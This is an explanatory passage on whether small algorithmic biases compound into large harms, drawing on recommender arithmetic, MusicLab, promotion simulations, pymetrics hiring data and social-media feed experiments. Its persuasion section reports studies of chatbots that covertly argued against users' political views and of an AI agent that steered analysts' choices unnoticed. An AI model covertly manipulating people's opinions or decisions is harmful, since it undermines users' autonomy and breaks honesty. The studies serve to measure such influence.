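
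### What European researchers can ask for

The company holds the best evidence for such an estimate, and the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a right to it. This right covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can ask for data already public on the service, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator.

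Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation and independent of commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of data that researchers may request, including data on individual users' exposure to content, data used to personalise recommendations, data on ad targeting, and the results of tests that a company ran before launching a feature.

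Those test results could provide much of the evidence this kind of attribution needs. If the invented company had tested its bonus on a random tenth of its traffic, a researcher with the results could calculate the shift and the attributable fraction without sending any requests. But the company would have chosen the baseline, which might be the previous release with its own bias.

A company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a data request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can get only existing data and can't make a company run a new experiment or replay its logs. The European Commission has stronger powers and can order a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. Enforcement has begun with the easier part of the law, which covers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined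 X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data.

Someone suing a platform can't use Article 40 to collect evidence, because the application has to be for research. But the research results must be public, so a claimant could cite a published estimate of the shift.

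## Whether small shifts add up to large harms

An auditor who has measured a shift on one day and traced its cause still doesn't know its effect over a year. The effects of many small shifts can add up, compound as each shift enlarges the next, or fade. Several systems can also shift in the same direction, so the same people lose repeatedly.

### One first day, three possible years

Suppose the bonus in the invented system starts at 0.01 and then changes. It might grow by 1% a day if clicks on the favoured item feed back into its score, or shrink by 1% a day if users tire of the item and the system learns from that.

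| Bonus | Extra recommendations, day 1 | Extra recommendations, day 365 | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a day | 90,000 | 3.9 million | 358 million |
| Stays the same | 90,000 | 90,000 | 33 million |
| Shrinks 1% a day | 90,000 | 2,300 | 8.8 million |

The first day's audit gives the same result in all three cases, but the yearly totals differ by a factor of 40. If each day's effect is a fraction g of the day before, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − g) times the first day's effect. With g at 0.99, even a permanent bonus does no more than about 100 times the first day's harm. Growth is also limited, because no item can get more than all the recommendations, but the effect can grow a great deal before reaching that limit.

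### When effects simply add

Simple addition needs no feedback, only an effect that persists while chance variation cancels. The psychologist Robert Abelson (1985) gave the standard illustration in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*. Abelson asked how much of the variation in whether a baseball player gets a hit, in a single turn at bat, comes from differences in skill. If players average a hit in 27% of turns, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between players, the answer is

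0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.3%

Psychologists whom Abelson asked had guessed 25%. Both intuitions are partly right, because over a season of 500 turns at bat, the same differences in skill explain about 61% of the variation in players' batting averages.

If half of all requests come with the invented bonus, it explains even less of the variation in whether the favoured item appears, about 0.0002%, but it still moves 90,000 recommendations a day. So a tiny share of variance is a poor reason to dismiss a shift. But baseball suits the argument unusually well, because a good batter stays good all season and every hit counts for the same batter. We can add up a recommender's shift in the same way only if it meets the premises of the multiplication argument.

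### Feedback from popularity

Popularity is the most obvious way a small shift can grow, because people choose what others have chosen and rankers promote what people choose. A simple model called a Pólya urn shows why timing matters. Ten songs start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one song, and the chance of picking a song equals its share of the downloads so far.

Each song's expected share stays at 10%, but its actual share settles at a level that varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. One extra download at the start raises a song's expected final share from 10% to 2/11, or 18%. If every song already has 100 downloads, one extra raises the expected share only to 101/1,001, or 10.09%, the same as the favoured item's probability in the invented system. Under this rule, feedback preserves an early advantage without enlarging it on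 average, though stronger feedback would enlarge it.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested real feedback on a music website, usually known as MusicLab, with 14,341 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, and showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Comparing the worlds shows how differently the same songs might have done, which no one can observe in a single real market.

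In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts wrote in a 2007 *New York Times* article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, that the song "Lockdown" came 26th when people chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another.

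The researchers first ran the experiment with the songs placed at random in a grid. When they ran it again with the songs listed in order of downloads, as a popularity-based recommender would list them, both inequality and unpredictability increased. The results are good evidence that feedback magnifies early accidents, but they don't show how far it would magnify a deliberate bonus, because the researchers didn't give any song a bonus.

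A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), came closer. Its 12,207 participants used a similar market in which the researchers had inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but the market as a whole had fewer downloads than it would have had with accurate counts. The experiment shows that false popularity can last and that quality can partly correct it. But inverting a chart is a far larger intervention than the invented bonus of a hundredth of a point, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger at that size.

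### Small biases in promotion

The best-known argument that tiny biases compound comes from a computer simulation in *Male–Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996). The simulated company had eight levels and started with equal numbers of men and women at each. Everyone had a performance score, and men's scores were slightly higher on average. In each round, 15% of employees left at random and the highest scorers below moved up to fill the gaps. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when sex explained 1% of the variation in scores, and 29% when it explained 5%.

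Part of that result comes from selecting extreme scores, not from build-up over time. If gender accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, the average man scores about a fifth of a standard deviation above the average woman. A company that picked the top 2% of a mixed pool in a single round would then give women only 38% of the places. A small difference in averages always becomes proportionally larger at the extremes, and this applies to any ranker that shows a few items out of thousands.

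Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, replaced the general bias with six specific ones drawn from earlier studies, such as giving women less credit for a successful project. They set the biases so that sex explained about 2% of the variation in credit, and men gained on average only 3% more than women from a success. Men again came to dominate the upper levels. Small, frequent biases contributed most to this result. Career-making projects counted three times as much as ordinary ones, but unequal access to them arose too seldom to reshape the whole company. The few women who reached the top had more successes than the men there.

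These results follow from a model's assumptions. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) found that the original simulation produces its result only after decades of typical promotion cycles, and only if the gap in average ratings stays constant, ratings are equally spread within each sex, and departures are random and infrequent. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance. Differences in spread could matter more than differences in averages.

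A recommender completes its cycles far faster than a company promotes managers, so a small shift would not need decades to add up. It is harder to assume that the shift keeps the same direction, because platforms often change their ranking weights. The simulation is therefore a reason to check whether a shift persists from one release to the next, but it is weak evidence that any particular shift does.

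### Rejected everywhere

Losses can also build up because many systems make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose people apply to ten employers, each of which rejects 40% of applicants. If everyone faces the same risk of rejection and the decisions are independent, about one person in 10,000 will be rejected by all ten. Now suppose that 5% of people face a 95% risk at every employer, and the rest face 37%. The average rejection rate is still 40%, but 3% of people are rejected by all ten. An audit of each employer's selection rate would find no difference between the two situations.

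The records of the hiring company pymetrics can be used to test this because they follow the same applicants across employers. Bommasani and colleagues call it *systemic rejection* when every system that assesses a person rejects them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at pymetrics's average rate of 41.8%, these figures would be about 3% and 0.016%. Those estimates are rough, since some positions reject far more people than others. Bommasani and colleagues built a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figures exceed it for every number of applications.

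Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. Forty-two of the models also served more than one employer, which guaranteed an applicant the same score at each, though this affected few applicants.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications of Kline, Rose and Walters. They treated applications with the same name and other tested traits as one applicant, and counted how often that applicant heard from nobody. The results were close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). The researchers suggest that the excess of systemic rejection may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

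That comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, while Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Even employers who judged applicants separately and sensibly would often reject the same weak candidates, and this alone would push systemic rejection above the rate expected if rejections were independent. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding. Rejections do cluster, but the data aren't enough to determine how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

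The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, which no study of human recruiters could do. None of the 939 people with usable results was rejected by every model, and each was recommended by at least 52. Because nobody applies everywhere, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

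### Does a shared algorithm exclude more people?

Critics call the use of one algorithm by many employers an *algorithmic monoculture*, and worry that it locks some people out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that it does not necessarily leave more people jobless. A firm that loses its first choice hires the next candidate on the list, so with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking.

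Their small example has three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and isn't hired in two of them. If the firms rank separately, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and that candidate isn't hired in 12. Either way, the candidate has a one in three chance of not being hired. A shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired everybody above a fixed score, but then, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, using different algorithms would have to create extra jobs.

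This is consistent with the pymetrics findings. Pymetrics recommended everyone above a fixed score, so its screening could exclude more people from consideration without changing the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think consideration is worth little unless it changes who gets hired. They also dispute that people screened out by an algorithm never had a chance, comparing them to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance at the championship when the season began.

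Their argument about numbers is sound for one round of hiring, but it applies less well to how long each person stays out of work. If the shared ranking never changes, the same ten people could lose in every round, while separate rankings would tend to rotate the losses. Since long unemployment makes later interviews less likely, the total harm may be greater when the same ten people are out of work for a year than when a different ten are out of work each month. Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information that several independent judgements would supply. They also think a shared ranking helps auditors, because discrimination is easier to find in one ranking than in the interaction of 90.

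As with jobs, the total number of recommendations is fixed, since 100 million requests produce 100 million recommendations under any algorithm. Correlation between platforms changes how the losses are distributed. Suppose a provider sells through five platforms, and each raises or lowers the provider's recommendations by 10,000 a day. If the directions are independent, the provider's total typically changes by about 22,000. If all five platforms rely on the same model, it changes by 50,000, and a drop of that size is much more likely to push a business past a threshold such as closing.

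### Persuasion that fades

Opinions are a harder case for the idea that small effects accumulate, because people forget and hear other arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers contacted participants again a month after a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If an effect of one percentage point shrank to 40% of its size every month, a fresh one-point push each month would never build to more than 1.7 points, while simple addition would predict 12 after a year. (A single follow-up can't show whether the fading continues at that rate, and the part that survives the first month may last longer.)

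Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, directly tested whether the effects of covert persuasion accumulate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

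Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. This is the most relevant experiment so far on whether many small conversational nudges add up to a large shift, and for this policy they did not. The reason is less clear. A chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may have few chances to argue, so the small effect could be due to too few arguments as much as to the effect of each one fading.

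The one-point estimate is also small relative to what a study of this size can detect. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier views, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for those views would lower it, perhaps a lot. The experiment is better evidence against a large effect than for an effect of exactly one point. Among 10 million users, one point would be 100,000 people, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that could matter in a close election.

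Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power chatbots show in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is a reasonable argument against predictions of mass manipulation, but a weaker one against diffuse effects, which nobody would expect to notice through casual observation.

AI influence on work decisions may be large without accumulating. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent that leaned toward one of two defensible choices at each step, picked by coin toss. The analysts followed its lean 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their later explanations of their choices. Because the lean was random, its effects would mostly cancel across a profession, but a commercial model with a consistent lean would push all its users the same way.

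### Changing the feed

In field experiments on social media, people keep using their own accounts, which avoids the artificial setting of a single conversation. The experiments tested different changes and produced different results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The switch changed what people saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues objected, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the study, so the newest-first feed was compared with a safer algorithm than usual.

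In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking on X without the company's help. They had 1,256 people install a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would keep growing.

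The longest of the X experiments gives the best evidence of feedback. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other party didn't measurably change.

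Moving people the other way, from the ranked feed to the newest-first one, had no comparable effect. The researchers say this is because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose accounts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, can therefore miss how the algorithm has already changed users' choices. The same problem limits the YouTube bot study described earlier.

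All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms used by many millions. If changing the algorithm also altered what people's friends posted, or what politicians found worth saying, the comparisons would not detect it, because both groups would be reading the same posts. The effect of changing everyone's feed could be larger or smaller than the individual effects suggest.

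### The argument over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects add up, most fiercely over the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Two reviews found average correlations of 0.15 and 0.24 between race IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour, so the scores explained about 2% or 6% of the variation. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argued in *Statistically small effects of the Implicit Association Test can have societally large effects* that even the lower figure could matter a great deal, because a small effect can reach many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

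Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), whose own review had produced the lower figure, replied in *Using the IAT to predict ethnic and racial discrimination*. They thought the societal significance of such effects was simply unknown. A correlation from laboratory studies might not carry over to decisions by police or employers, and nobody had shown that the effects would accumulate there. (Mitchell and Oswald also worked on the replication of the promotion simulation.)

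Oswald and colleagues seem right about the burden of proof. Greenwald and colleagues show that a small correlation is compatible with large harm, so an effect can't be dismissed for its size alone. But the total harm depends on whether the effect persists, and neither a correlation measured once nor the table of three possible years shows whether it does.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) worry that psychologists have gone from dismissing small effects out of habit to accepting them out of habit. They ask anyone who calls an effect important to describe the processes that might amplify it and those that might counteract it, in enough detail for others to check. An argument based only on the number of people affected, or only on the effect's size, would not meet this standard.

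People who expect large harms from small shifts in recommenders would have to show that a shift keeps the same direction across successive releases, and that the losses fall on someone who can't easily recover them elsewhere. If they claim that the shift compounds, they also need repeated measurements in which it grows. Finding that popular items become more popular isn't enough, because better items would also become more popular.

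People who expect the harm to stay small need just as much evidence. They could run an equivalence test on outcomes after several months, with a margin based on the total harm rather than the loss per person. Or they could show how the shift is offset, for example that users who missed a vacancy on one site usually found it on another.

A long experiment could show whether the shift stays constant, grows or shrinks. The invented company could withhold the bonus from a random 1% of users for a year, which would cover a million requests a day. Over the final month, the standard error for that group would be about 0.005 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a shift that stayed at 0.09 points from one that grew to almost 4 or shrank nearly to zero.

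The company would have to keep the two groups' click counts separate. If everyone's clicks fed the same popularity score, the favoured item's gains among the other 99% would raise its score for the 1% as well, and the comparison would miss most of the compounding. MusicLab avoided this problem by showing participants only the download counts from their own world.
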